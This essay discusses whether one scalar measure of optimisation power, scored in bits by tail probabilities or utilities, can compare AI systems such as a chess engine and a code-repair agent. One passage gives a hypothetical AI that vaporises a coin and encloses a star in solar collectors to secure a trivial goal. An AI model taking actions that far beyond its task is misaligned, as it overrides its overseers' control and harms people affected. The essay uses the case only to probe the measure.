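# Measuring optimisation power across AI systems: whether a single scalar measure is possible

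## What optimisation power is and what a common scale needs

Optimisation power is how strongly a system pushes outcomes towards some objective. Researchers in artificial intelligence theory use the term for AI systems, but also for natural selection, human engineers and the algorithms that train neural networks. Several people have proposed ways to measure it, usually in bits, but no definition is generally accepted. It is even less clear whether a single number could measure it across systems with different objectives, environments and methods.

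Suppose a chess engine wins 90 of 100 games against a strong opponent, and an agent that runs on a language model edits code to repair 60 of 100 reported software faults. The percentages don't show which system optimises harder, because a won game and a repaired fault need not be equally difficult or valuable. One could instead compare how far each system shifts results from what would have happened without it, how much computation each uses, or how quickly each improved in training. These comparisons may well give different answers, and writers have used "optimisation power" for more than one of these quantities. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) attach the phrase to a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A chess engine is narrow by that definition, however well it plays.

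### Movement up an ordering

Dovetail, a research group that studies the mathematics of agents, gives the most general definition in its reference page *Optimization*. An optimising system is one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. A state is a description of the system at one moment, and a trajectory is the series of states it passes through. The system doesn't need a mind or a wish. A ball that rolls into a valley qualifies if lower positions rank higher, and the repair agent qualifies if programs with fewer faults rank higher.

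An ordering has to be consistent, so if state A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2008 essays gave the idea its usual form, points out in one of them, *Optimization*, that evolution sometimes breaks this rule. One variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A population in this cycle keeps changing without moving up any consistent ordering.

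Somebody must also supply or infer the ordering, and with enough freedom in choosing it, they could describe any behaviour as optimisation. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to check whether the supposed goal helps predict the outcome. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win far more easily than they can predict its moves, so describing it in terms of a goal is useful. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that an ordering alone shows whether a trajectory goes up, but comparing how strongly two trajectories optimise typically requires more structure, such as probabilities or a utility function.

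### Result, effort and speed

Much of the confusion about optimisation power comes from failing to distinguish between result, effort and speed of improvement. The result is how good an outcome the system brings about. The effort is the computation, trials, energy or time that the search for that outcome uses. The speed of improvement is how fast training or selection makes the system itself better.

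A commenter on *Optimization* objects that if the resources used don't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. Yudkowsky's essay already allows for this by treating intelligence as efficient optimisation, the result divided by the resources used. He recalls a researcher who proposed measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and replies that this counts resources as if they were results.

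Very different results can also take the same effort. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that reviews several proposed measures, describes two equally easy buttons to press, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Effort can also differ when the results are equally improbable. The discussion under Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) compares two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and one with many. A random jump is equally unlikely to land on the highest point of either. A climber that always steps uphill easily reaches the top of the single hill, but in the other landscape it will probably stop on a lower summit. Yudkowsky answers that this difference is one of effort, and that effort depends on who is searching, because a problem that defeats one method is trivial for another. That seems right, but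 it makes effort harder to state than a result. One can state a result without knowing anything about the method, whereas a figure for effort always refers to a particular searcher and to a decision about which work to count. For Deep Blue, one must decide whether to count the programmers' work, which was done once, along with the search that the program repeats in every game.

Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time. Yudkowsky uses the term for an amount of optimisation, regardless of how long it takes. Neither quantity measures how fast a system improves during training. A finished chess engine whose weights no longer change has stopped improving but can still win, while a network in its first hour of training may improve very fast and lose every game.

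### The ingredients of a measure

The outcome space is the set of results a system could bring about, which in chess are loss, draw and win. A preference ordering ranks these results from worst to best, here loss, draw, win, but does not specify how much better one is than another.

A utility function gives each outcome a number so that gambles can be ranked by their average utility. Another comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why an ordering of outcomes is not enough for this. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B with a probability of 30% and to D with 70%; another leads to A with 40% and to E with 60%. The ordering alone doesn't determine which action is better. With utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions average 2.4. If E's utility is 5 instead of 4, the second action averages 3.0 and is better, although the ordering of the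 states is unchanged. Utility functions of this kind come from a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, by which an agent whose choices among gambles meet some mild consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. The theorem doesn't fix the unit or the zero, so multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant to them (a positive affine transformation) leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

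The default distribution gives the probability of each outcome if the system does not act, and the achieved distribution gives those probabilities when it does. For the repair agent, the default might be a one-in-four chance that an ordinary automatic update removes the fault anyway. "Does not act" can mean either that the agent stays switched off or that some standard action replaces its own.

Each bit corresponds to a halving of probability. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and a one-in-eight event carries three. Yudkowsky's measure applies this formula to the default probability of doing at least as well as the system did. A score of 20 bits means that a result at least as good would otherwise occur roughly once in a million attempts.

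Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one whole distribution is from another. For an achieved distribution *q* and a default distribution *p*, it is the sum, over all outcomes *x*, of *q*(*x*) log₂(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)). If the agent raises the chance of a repair from one in four to one in two, the divergence from the default is about 0.21 bits. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19 bits.

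### Three kinds of scale

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty in 1932, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation can be measured. The members argued for seven years without reaching agreement. One of them held that a numerical law of sensation is meaningless until someone explains what adding two sensations means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by the changes one can make to the numbers without making them less useful.

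An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Places in a race, for example, show who beat whom, but not whether the gap was a second or a minute, so numbering the first three places 1, 5 and 40 would lose no information. Mineral hardness is another example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*.

Celsius is an interval scale, so its unit and its zero are both arbitrary. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second is "twice as hot" only in Celsius. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, zero is a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice 100 kelvin. Length is also measured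 on a ratio scale, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is twice as long in centimetres.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's categories as a guide to statistical practice. Stevens himself granted that averaging ranks, though strictly improper, often leads to fruitful results. This section needs only the more modest rule that a claim should not depend on an arbitrary choice of unit or zero.

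By that rule, a preference ordering is ordinal and utility is an interval scale. If a loss, a draw and a win have utilities of 0, ½ and 1, a win appears to have twice the utility of a draw. Multiplying by 20 and adding 10 changes the utilities to 10, 20 and 30, and a win then appears to have one and a half times the utility of a draw. Only the equality of the steps from loss to draw and from draw to win is a fact about the player. Comparing two systems is harder. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can be converted into each other because both thermometers respond to the same temperature. The chess engine's utilities and the repair agent's utilities have no such shared quantity, so a gain of 0.5 for the one and a gain of 300 for the other are not comparable as they stand.

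Bits look much better in this respect, because probabilities have no arbitrary unit or zero. An event that was certain to happen has zero bits, and the only free choice is the base of the logarithm, which fixes the unit. It is therefore meaningful to say that four bits is twice two bits. No theory of scales can settle whether it is also twice as much optimisation.

### What one number would have to do

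A scalar measure (a single number) that worked across systems would have to give the same result when the same facts are described differently, for example with a different unit of utility or a different list of outcomes. Suppose an evaluator simply counts outcomes. If the list has two, "repaired" and "not repaired", a repair falls in the best half and scores one bit. If the evaluator divides "not repaired" into seven kinds of failure, the same repair falls in the best eighth and scores three bits.

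The number would also have to rank systems sensibly. A system that changes nothing should score zero, and of two agents that start from the same default on the same faults, the one with the better results should score higher. KL divergence alone fails the second requirement because it measures change in any direction, including change for the worse. If the default chance of repair is one in four, an agent that prevents every repair is about 0.42 bits from the default, twice the score of the agent that raised the chance to one half.

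Finally, the number would have to mean the same thing in chess as in software, and calling the unit a "bit" in both does not guarantee that. The physicist Percy Bridgman warned in 1927 that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing pulses of light are, strictly, two concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought calling both "length" was justified as long as the results agreed within experimental error, and he wanted experiments to check the agreement whenever a concept was extended to a new domain. It is hard to say what experiment could make that check for a bit of chess and a bit of software repair.

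Recent proposals address the problem by fixing the conditions under which systems are compared. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) scores AI systems by how few bits are enough to reconstruct a target object with the system's help, in five settings that range from chess moves to protein sequences. The comparison assumes a fixed task distribution, interface and computation budget. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses empowerment, the number of bits that a system's actions can reliably convey to its own later observations, which measures control without reference to any goal. Comparing systems this way requires the same resolution, meaning the same rule for which observations count as different. The chess engine and the repair agent share neither tasks nor interface, and there is no obvious common resolution for a chessboard and a code base.

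### The precedent of information theory

The hope for a universal unit comes from Claude Shannon. Before his 1948 paper, "information" was an informal word. Shannon ignored what a message means and considered only its probability *p*, so the same formula, −log₂ *p*, applied to a telegram, a telephone call or the position of a switch. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and ten such devices store ten. The unit was also useful in theorems, such as the one showing that a noisy line can carry messages reliably only up to a maximum rate, called the channel capacity. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimisation could have a similar unit.

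An optimising system narrows down what happens, much as a message narrows down what its receiver thinks possible. *Measuring Optimization Power* links optimisation to entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, using the example of a switch that will either save or destroy the world and whose setting nobody knows. Forcing the switch into the right position removes one bit of entropy from something people care about. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that bit must go elsewhere, for instance into waste heat, which nobody cares about.

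Shannon needed only a probability distribution, but a measure of optimisation also needs a ranking of outcomes. Its default distribution describes what would have happened if the system had not acted, which no one can observe once it has. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) deliberately follows Shannon's approach. It sets aside morality, market price and human preference, and defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal. This leaves open how to compare progress towards different goals.

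Two questions follow. The first is whether any combination of a ranking of outcomes, a default distribution, a scale of value and a measure of search effort can produce a number that means the same for the chess engine and the repair agent. The second is whether the gradient-based training of neural networks follows a law of the same form as biologists' exact results on the speed of selection and, if so, whether that law provides a common unit. One of those results is Fisher's theorem, by which selection alone raises mean fitness (the expected number of offspring) at a rate set by the variance in fitness.

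## Scoring an outcome by the chance of matching it without optimisation

The measure that Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 needs only a preference ordering and a default distribution. One ranks the outcomes from worst to best, takes the result that the system achieved, and adds up the default probabilities of that result and of everything that ranks at least as high. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of this sum. For a result *x* and a default distribution *p*:

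score(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(outcomes at least as good as *x*)

These outcomes form the upper end, or tail, of the default distribution, so the formula can be called a "tail-probability measure". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* illustrates it with a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely by default, the chance of doing at least as well is two in eight, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the score depends on their probabilities as well as their ranking. For example, if the best two each have a default probability of 1 in 64, the second-best scores 5 bits.

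Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are usually tiny. Someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, and a trillion attempts correspond to only about 40 bits.

A comment on the same essay gives an example that recurs throughout the debate. Someone builds a robot to tidy a room, which can end up either tidy or untidy. The builder puts the chance that the room would become tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. The robot scores 11 bits if it tidies the room and 0 if the room stays untidy. The formula never gives a negative score, so a robot that wrecks a tidy room also scores 0.

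### Averaging over possible results

Luck can affect a single score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines a machine that works on a puzzle with eight equally likely states and always leaves it in either the best state or the second-best. Three attempts might score 2, 2 and 3 bits, although the machine reaches the best state nearly every time in the long run. The total score across attempts also grows with use, so a machine that solves the puzzle perfectly twice has 6 bits instead of 3, which is odd if the figure describes the machine. The commenter therefore suggests using the term "optimization power" only for the expected score per attempt.

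*Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise defines the power of an action as the average score of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under the achieved distribution. A robot that tidies the room half the time averages 5.5 bits. Suppose a repair agent removes 60% of faults, where an automatic update would have removed 25%. Each success scores 2 bits, so the average is 1.2 bits.

An agent that changes nothing still averages 0.5 bits, a quarter of 2, because it gets credit for repairs that would have happened anyway. With eight equally likely outcomes, such an agent averages about 1.09 bits, and with a very large number of finely graded outcomes, about 1.44. Subtracting the default's own average corrects this. The idle agent then scores 0, the agent that repairs 60% scores 0.7, and an agent that prevents every repair scores −0.5, so harm counts against it. The corrected average still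 uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another.

### A high score as evidence of an optimiser

Yudkowsky also meant the score to help detect optimisers. The tail probability measures how surprising a result would be if no optimiser were present, and he thinks it can be used directly in Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Highly optimised results would then be strong evidence of an optimiser.

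One commenter objects that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if only chance is at work. Bayesian updating instead uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result if an optimiser is present divided by its probability if none is. Suppose we know in advance that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then show that no optimiser was at work, even though the probability of doing at least that well by chance is only 1 in 1,024.

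The commenter concedes that the score works as evidence if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Even then, it needs a correction. Suppose an optimiser has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100. If outcomes are finely graded, the default chance of scoring between 10 and 11 bits is 1/1,024 minus 1/2,048, which is 1/2,048. The likelihood ratio is about 20, which is respectable evidence but much weaker than one might infer from the tail probability of 1 in 1,024. Each additional bit doubles the ratio, so under this assumption the score and the strength of the evidence, measured in bits, differ only by a constant.

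The evidence also disappears if someone chooses the goal after seeing the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, and anyone could claim afterwards that a mind wanted that sequence and credit the mind with 30 bits. The supposed goal fails Yudkowsky's test of helping to predict the outcome, because specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits.

### Counting states or predicting events

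Every score so far depends on the default distribution. Yudkowsky describes this distribution as a measure on the space of outcomes and suggests that one could count the outcomes if the list is finite, which treats them all as equally likely. The preferred approach in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is to base the distribution on beliefs about what would happen if the system did not act.

Different defaults can give very different scores. Suppose a program crashes because of a wrong entry in a configuration file. The entry is 20 binary digits long, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible entries makes the program run. A repair agent finds it. If the default treats every entry as equally likely, the repair scores 20 bits. If the default is instead what would have happened without the agent, and there was an even chance that an automatic update would have installed the maker's correction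 the same day, the repair scores 1 bit. Both scores are calculated correctly, because the right entry is very rare among possible entries and the agent made only a modest difference to whether the program would run.

People also tend to use what a human finds easy as the default, without noticing. Yudkowsky notes that a solution that seems obvious to a human observer also seems probable, and so earns little credit, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. If a competent technician would correct the file 99 times in 100, the agent's repair is worth about 0.01 bits by that standard. He thinks this is one reason people could look at the AI programs of 2008 and conclude that there had been no progress. They were comparing the programs with what a person finds easy, and the programs fell short of that.

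A score based on counting outcomes depends on which outcomes are listed, as it did with the seven kinds of failed repair, although counting is attractive because it seems to need no assumptions about the world. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of a search for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Searching all programs smaller than ten gigabytes instead of all those smaller than one makes practically no difference, since the good programs are in both sets. But the longer list raises the same program's score by about 72 billion bits, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length. If length has no upper limit, the programs cannot all be given equal probability. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a similar point about physics: if one adds a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break down,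 and ranks them all below the outcome in which the laws hold, then an ordinary day gets a very high score. A default based on beliefs avoids this, because it gives those added outcomes practically no probability.

With continuous outcomes, counting becomes measuring volume, and the volume depends on the coordinates. Suppose a machine cuts square metal plates with sides of up to one metre, larger plates are better, and it cuts one with 90-centimetre sides. If all side lengths are equally likely by default, the tail probability is 0.1 and the score is about 3.3 bits. If all areas are equally likely, the tail probability is 0.19 and the score is about 2.4 bits. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a research note that tries to connect decision theory with optimisation, observes in its discussion that entropy has the same problem, since its continuous versions also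 rely on a choice of coordinates or of an underlying measure.

Another commenter on the 2008 essay would replace counting with a Solomonoff prior, which gives an outcome more probability the shorter the computer programs that produce it. This can change the score greatly. For example, if the task is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ, only all zeros and all ones qualify, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits by counting. A few lines of code can print either sequence, so under a Solomonoff prior the score would fall to roughly the length of that code. The commenter who devised the task had contrasted it with writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song, which seems much harder but scores lower by counting because many more sequences qualify. Yudkowsky replied, as he did about the two landscapes, that difficulty depends on the searcher. The first task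 would be harder for a searcher that could only submit sequences at random and learn whether they passed. That is true, but it only makes counting the right default for searchers of that kind, and few systems of interest search that way.

Beliefs about what would otherwise happen are better for measuring a system's effect, but they need a deadline. For this reason, *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. It treats the probability of a state as an imprecise way to express the probability that the world passes through that state during some interval. If a fault would otherwise have a 1 in 16 chance of disappearing within a day and a 15 in 16 chance within a year, an agent that repairs it this afternoon scores 4 bits against a one-day deadline and about 0.09 bits against a one-year deadline.

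### Taking the system out of the world

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker is sceptical of any measure that depends on prior probabilities. Such a measure seems to imply that the more one knows about an agent's inner workings, the less optimised its results are. A programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm knows where it will end up, so for that programmer it would no longer be an optimiser. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* raises a similar puzzle. An optimiser is supposed to hit a small target, but an observer who knows the optimiser is there also knows that the world will probably end up in that target, so the target isn't small by the observer's own probabilities.

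The room-tidying robot was a reply to Baker. Its 11 bits come from uncertainty about whether the room would be tidy without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot itself, whose builder may know every line of its code and be certain that it will succeed. More knowledge can therefore raise or lower the score. If the builder learns that the only other person with a key is abroad, and lowers the default chance of a tidy room to 1 in 65,536, the score rises to 16 bits. If the builder learns instead that a cleaner may be coming, and raises the chance to one half, the score falls to 1 bit.

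This answers Baker's original objection, but not a more general version of it. If the builder also knows everything about the room without the robot, and the physics involves no chance, then the builder knows whether the room would have been tidy. The default probability is then either 1 or 0, and a successful robot scores either zero or infinitely many bits. The figure of 11 therefore depends on the builder's ignorance of keys and cleaners, though not on ignorance of the robot. Another observer with better information about the cleaner would be right to give a different figure.

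The commenter who proposed the robot also suggests replacing the imagined worlds with an experiment. The experimenter sets up a messy room and records what happens with the robot in it, then sets up the room in the same way and records what happens without it. This can work for small scores. If 100 rooms without a robot all stay untidy, the chance of a tidy room is below about 3% (with 95% confidence), so a robot that tidies the room scores at least 5 bits. Confirming 11 bits would take about 6,000 rooms, and 40 bits would take trillions. The experimenter must also decide what "in the same way" means. Rooms that were identical in every detail would presumably all turn out alike, so a frequency between 0 and 1 appears only because the rooms differ in respects that the experimenter has left to vary. Choosing those respects is a large part of choosing a default distribution.

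It is also unclear what default should take the system's place. *Meaning and Agency* (2023), an essay on how one agent can recognise another, discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor doesn't know the city and can't predict the turns, but is confident of arriving. The default might be a car that turns at random at every junction. With twenty junctions, three ways to go at each and a single route that arrives in time, the chance of success is about one in 3.5 billion, and the friend scores almost 32 bits. *Meaning and Agency* calls this default artificial, because the visitor never believed the car would turn at random, and actually believes it will reach the airport whichever turns it takes. To construct the default, the visitor must forget the friend's competence and keep every other belief about the city. *Meaning and Agency* suggests that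 a general procedure for this would probably need an "agency detector" to identify what to forget, in which case the measure could not be used to find agents in the first place.

Thirty-two bits is the friend's advantage over a driver who turns at random, which was not a realistic alternative. If the friend had stayed at home, the visitor would probably have called a taxi, and measured against that, the friend's contribution would be a fraction of a bit.

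In the comments on *Meaning and Agency*, one reader doesn't find any of this very strange, because people judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation and taking the difference. The essay's author agrees that this often gives meaningful results but doubts that it has a satisfying mathematical version. The reader also suggests leaving the system in place and comparing its trajectory with all the possible ones, most of which presumably don't get nearly as far up the ordering. This avoids having to remove the agent but still requires a probability distribution over the trajectories.

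*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* proposes a solution for cases in which an agent may or may not be present. An observer who is unsure whether there is a robot in the flat already has a probability of finding the room tidy if there is none, and can use that. The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require the observer to forget anything. But rooms without a robot may differ from rooms with one in other ways. If people switch on their robots only when a room is very messy, half of the rooms without an active robot may be tidy, and a robot that should score 11 bits would score 1. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare treated with untreated patients, and they deal with it by assigning the treatment at random.

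*Meaning and Agency* tries to avoid an artificial default by relying only on Alice's honest beliefs. Alice "endorses" Bob with respect to a goal if, on learning Bob's choice, she would make the same choice were she pursuing that goal. This gives only a yes or a no, so the essay suggests that degrees might be recovered by asking whom Alice would follow after hearing from two advisers. A commenter shows that this need not produce a ranking. Suppose Alice has to guess a hidden coin flip and has three advisers, named here for convenience. Yvonne has seen the coin but misreports it a quarter of the time, Zoe misreports it once in a hundred times, and Xavier says "one" only when Zoe is wrong. Alice follows Zoe over Yvonne, and Yvonne over Xavier, whose report alone carries no information about the coin. But if she hears Zoe and Xavier, she will sometimes do the opposite of what Zoe reports, so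 Zoe doesn't beat Xavier. No single number per adviser can express these three results. The commenter suspects that such cases will always be possible when advisers carry information about each other.

### Tools, surroundings and credit

Even with an agreed default, the score can seem to reflect the system's surroundings more than the system itself. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A measure that counts possible states of the world misses this difference, because tacos are equally rare among the possible states in both places. A default that reflects the surroundings captures it. If a taco would turn up anyway with a probability of one half in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and about 20 bits in the desert. The commenter replies that this moves the whole problem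 into choosing the default, since working out what makes a taco less likely in a desert is most of what a measure of difficulty was supposed to do.

The criticism is fair, and the desert figure doesn't really measure difficulty anyway. Suppose a hiker has brought a taco in a rucksack. Without the hiker there would be no taco, so unzipping the bag scores 20 bits. Counting the packed rucksack as part of the surroundings, and asking only what would happen if the hiker did not open it, may give much the same answer. The 20 bits measure how much the outcome depended on the hiker, and an outcome can depend heavily on an action that takes no skill.

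A switch gives a more exact example. Suppose somebody wants ten doors all open. Each door can be open or shut, so there are 1,024 possible patterns. If the doors move independently and at random by default, getting them all open scores 10 bits. Now suppose an electrician wires all ten to one switch, which by default is equally likely to be on or off. Whoever flips the switch to open the doors produces the same pattern but scores only 1 bit, because the doors could only have been all open or all shut. Most of the credit correctly goes to the wiring, because the default removes the person but leaves the wiring in place. If the default removed the wiring too, flipping the switch would score 10 bits.

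A harder case comes from a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, who imagines that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far less probable results than Einstein can, without having become any cleverer. Another commenter asks what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power in general. Yudkowsky answers that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, which rightly concedes the point. The formula applies to a system in a particular position, not to the system alone. A brilliant AI system on a machine with no connection to the outside world scores zero on outside events, but with a network cable it may score hundreds of bits.

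The goal can limit the score just as severely. One commenter describes an AI system whose only aim is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The system vaporises the coin, then surrounds a star with solar collectors to power its checks that the coin is gone. It scores only about 1 bit on its goal, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway. However much a system changes the world, its score can't exceed minus the logarithm of the default probability of its best outcome.

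When several systems contribute to a result, their individual scores don't necessarily add up to the score for the whole. A commenter on *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a short essay on optimisation and probability, compares this to a chain of ten links. The chain would fail if any one link failed, so each link is 100% responsible and the total is 1,000%. Similarly, if two robots are both needed to tidy a room, each scores the full 11 bits. But if either robot would have tidied the room without the other, removing one makes no difference, so each scores zero even though together they score 11 bits.

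### The world or the observer

These examples have led to a dispute about what kind of thing the measure is. Baker compares it to defining atoms by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. He doubts that anyone could build an atomic theory on such a definition, even if it picked out the right objects. A reply to him argues that the tail probability only measures optimisation, as length measures objects. On this view, optimisation is defined by movement up an ordering, which happens or doesn't regardless of what anyone believes. Another commenter is unconvinced by the comparison with length, because length seems to belong to the object, whereas the default probability belongs to someone's picture of the world.

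*[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* argues that if optimisation means pushing the world into improbable states, it is unclear whether an asteroid that hits a planet optimises anything, because astronomers could predict the collision years ahead. Similarly, many people regard Elon Musk as a powerful optimiser, yet the success of Tesla and SpaceX would not have surprised a good enough predictor. A reader replies that the collision would not have happened in a world without the asteroid. The same answer worked for the robot, but here anybody who ranks collisions highly would have to give the asteroid an infinite score, because the probability of that collision without the asteroid is zero.

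Excluding the asteroid requires a separate test. The test that Deep Blue passed, whether the outcome is easier to predict than the moves, can exclude it if we also disturb the system along the way. A driver who meets a closed road finds another way to the airport, whereas an asteroid nudged early enough misses the planet. We can use this test to decide whether to apply the measure, but it doesn't change what the resulting number means.

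*Vingean Agency* (2022) treats the dependence on an observer as a feature of one kind of agency. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. If Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, Bob can't work out what she will do, but he can expect her actions to serve her goals at least as well as any plan he could devise. As Bob learns more, he begins to predict her actions directly, and this kind of agency vanishes. The essay describes Yudkowsky's measure as arguably one formal version of the idea. It also suggests that an observer can always return to a more ignorant point of view. For example, someone who knows how ants find the food in a kitchen will usually still think of them as simply finding it.

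A commenter sees no problem in this, because every abstraction becomes superfluous once somebody can calculate the layer beneath it. Anyone who could follow each molecule could predict that a helium balloon will rise without using the density of helium, but nobody concludes that something is wrong with density. The comparison is a good defence of using the concept of optimisation, but not of the number. Someone who knew the position of every molecule could still calculate the density, and would get the same answer as everybody else. A complete description of the room and the robot would not be enough to calculate the robot's 11 bits, because the calculation also requires knowing which facts the builder was unaware of, or which range of rooms to treat as alternatives.

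Thermodynamics has a similar difficulty, as the commenter with the tacos points out. Ice doesn't melt because people become less sure of its state, yet that seems to follow if entropy expresses an observer's uncertainty. One participant answers that an ice cube has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of water, meaning that a shorter computer program can describe its exact state. This is a fact about the ice, not about the observer. The participant hopes to show that a system is objectively being optimised when the complexity of its state falls, though the mathematics is unfinished. Such a measure would need no default distribution, but it would lose the ranking of outcomes. For example, a disk that a fault has filled with zeros has very low complexity, but its owner would probably rank that outcome last.

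*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* describes the measure as relative to a perspective and treats this as harmless, because the paper aims to explain how regarding a system as an optimiser helps someone form expectations about the world. That seems right for one observer and one system, but comparing two systems requires the same perspective for both.

### What two systems must share

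The safest comparison is between systems that have the same preference ordering and the same default distribution. Suppose two repair agents work on copies of the same faulty program, and one achieves a result with a default chance of 1 in 16 while the other's result had a default chance of 1 in 4. The first scores 4 bits and the second 2, and the 2-bit difference means that results as good as the first agent's are four times rarer by default. This holds only if the evaluators also use the same list of outcomes, the same deadline and the same information about what would otherwise happen. They must also draw the boundary of each system in the same place, so that one agent isn't credited with tools that count as surroundings for the other. For unreliable agents, they must compare averages per attempt instead of totals.

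Identical systems can receive different scores when their tasks differ. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two copies of one agent, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one, and asks whether a good measure should score them equally because they are built alike or give a higher score to the one that reaches its goal. The tail-probability measure gives the higher score to whichever achieves a result that was less likely by default. An agent that succeeds at a very easy task therefore scores only slightly higher than one that fails at an impossible task, which scores zero.

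Replacing both the chess engine and the repair agent with the same stand-in does not give a common standard, because the choice of stand-in can reverse their ranking. If the stand-in is a language model that beats the strong opponent once in 1,024 games and repairs half of the faults, each of the engine's wins is worth 10 bits and each of the agent's repairs 1 bit. With 90 wins and 60 repairs in 100 attempts each, the engine averages 9 bits and the agent 0.6. If the stand-in is instead a small model trained mostly on chess, which wins half of its games against the same opponent and repairs one fault in 1,024, the engine averages 0.9 bits and the agent 6. The engine's and the agent's results are the same in both comparisons, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either stand-in.

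## Counting how much better an outcome is: utility-based measures and their limits

The tail-probability measure records which outcomes a result beats, but not by how much. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objects that a score in bits therefore shows how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He sees no reason to fear an AI system whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

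Commenters reply that if a much rarer solution is hardly better, the problem itself leaves little room for improvement in that direction, and one of them thinks it is useful for the measure to show this. Another gives the example of someone who wants to maximise the chance that a plan succeeds, when half of all possible plans succeed at least 99% of the time. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 99%, and a hundred more bits can add at most one percentage point.

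The reply is right about the cause, but it doesn't give Armstrong what he wanted. To know whether a system's high score matters, one also has to know how value rises with rank, which requires a utility function rather than just an ordering. A further exchange in the same discussion illustrates the difference. An investor who wants as many dollars as possible and one who wants the highest logarithm of dollars rank all sums of money in the same order, but they rank gambles differently. Offered a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $10 or $400, the first investor takes the gamble, which is worth $205 on average. The second takes the $100, because the average base-10 logarithm is 1.8 for the gamble and 2 for the certain sum.

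### Whether an ordering is enough

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) says that the criterion for ranking states when measuring optimisation is "emphatically not a utility function". Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but someone who only wants to measure a system's optimisation can compare its starting and final states. Altair imagines space probes that land on a cratered planet and roll to the bottom of the craters, and a rocket that carries samples from the planet back to Earth. For the rocket, practically every state in which the samples are not on Earth is equally bad.

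Altair applies the tail-probability formula to each state and takes the difference between the two scores, which he calls relative optimisation. Suppose three coins are on a table and more heads are better. The default chance of at least one head is 7 in 8, so a state with one head scores 0.19 bits, while three heads score 3 bits. Going from one head to three therefore scores 2.81 bits, going back scores −2.81, and leaving the coins alone scores 0. He compares this with voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points.

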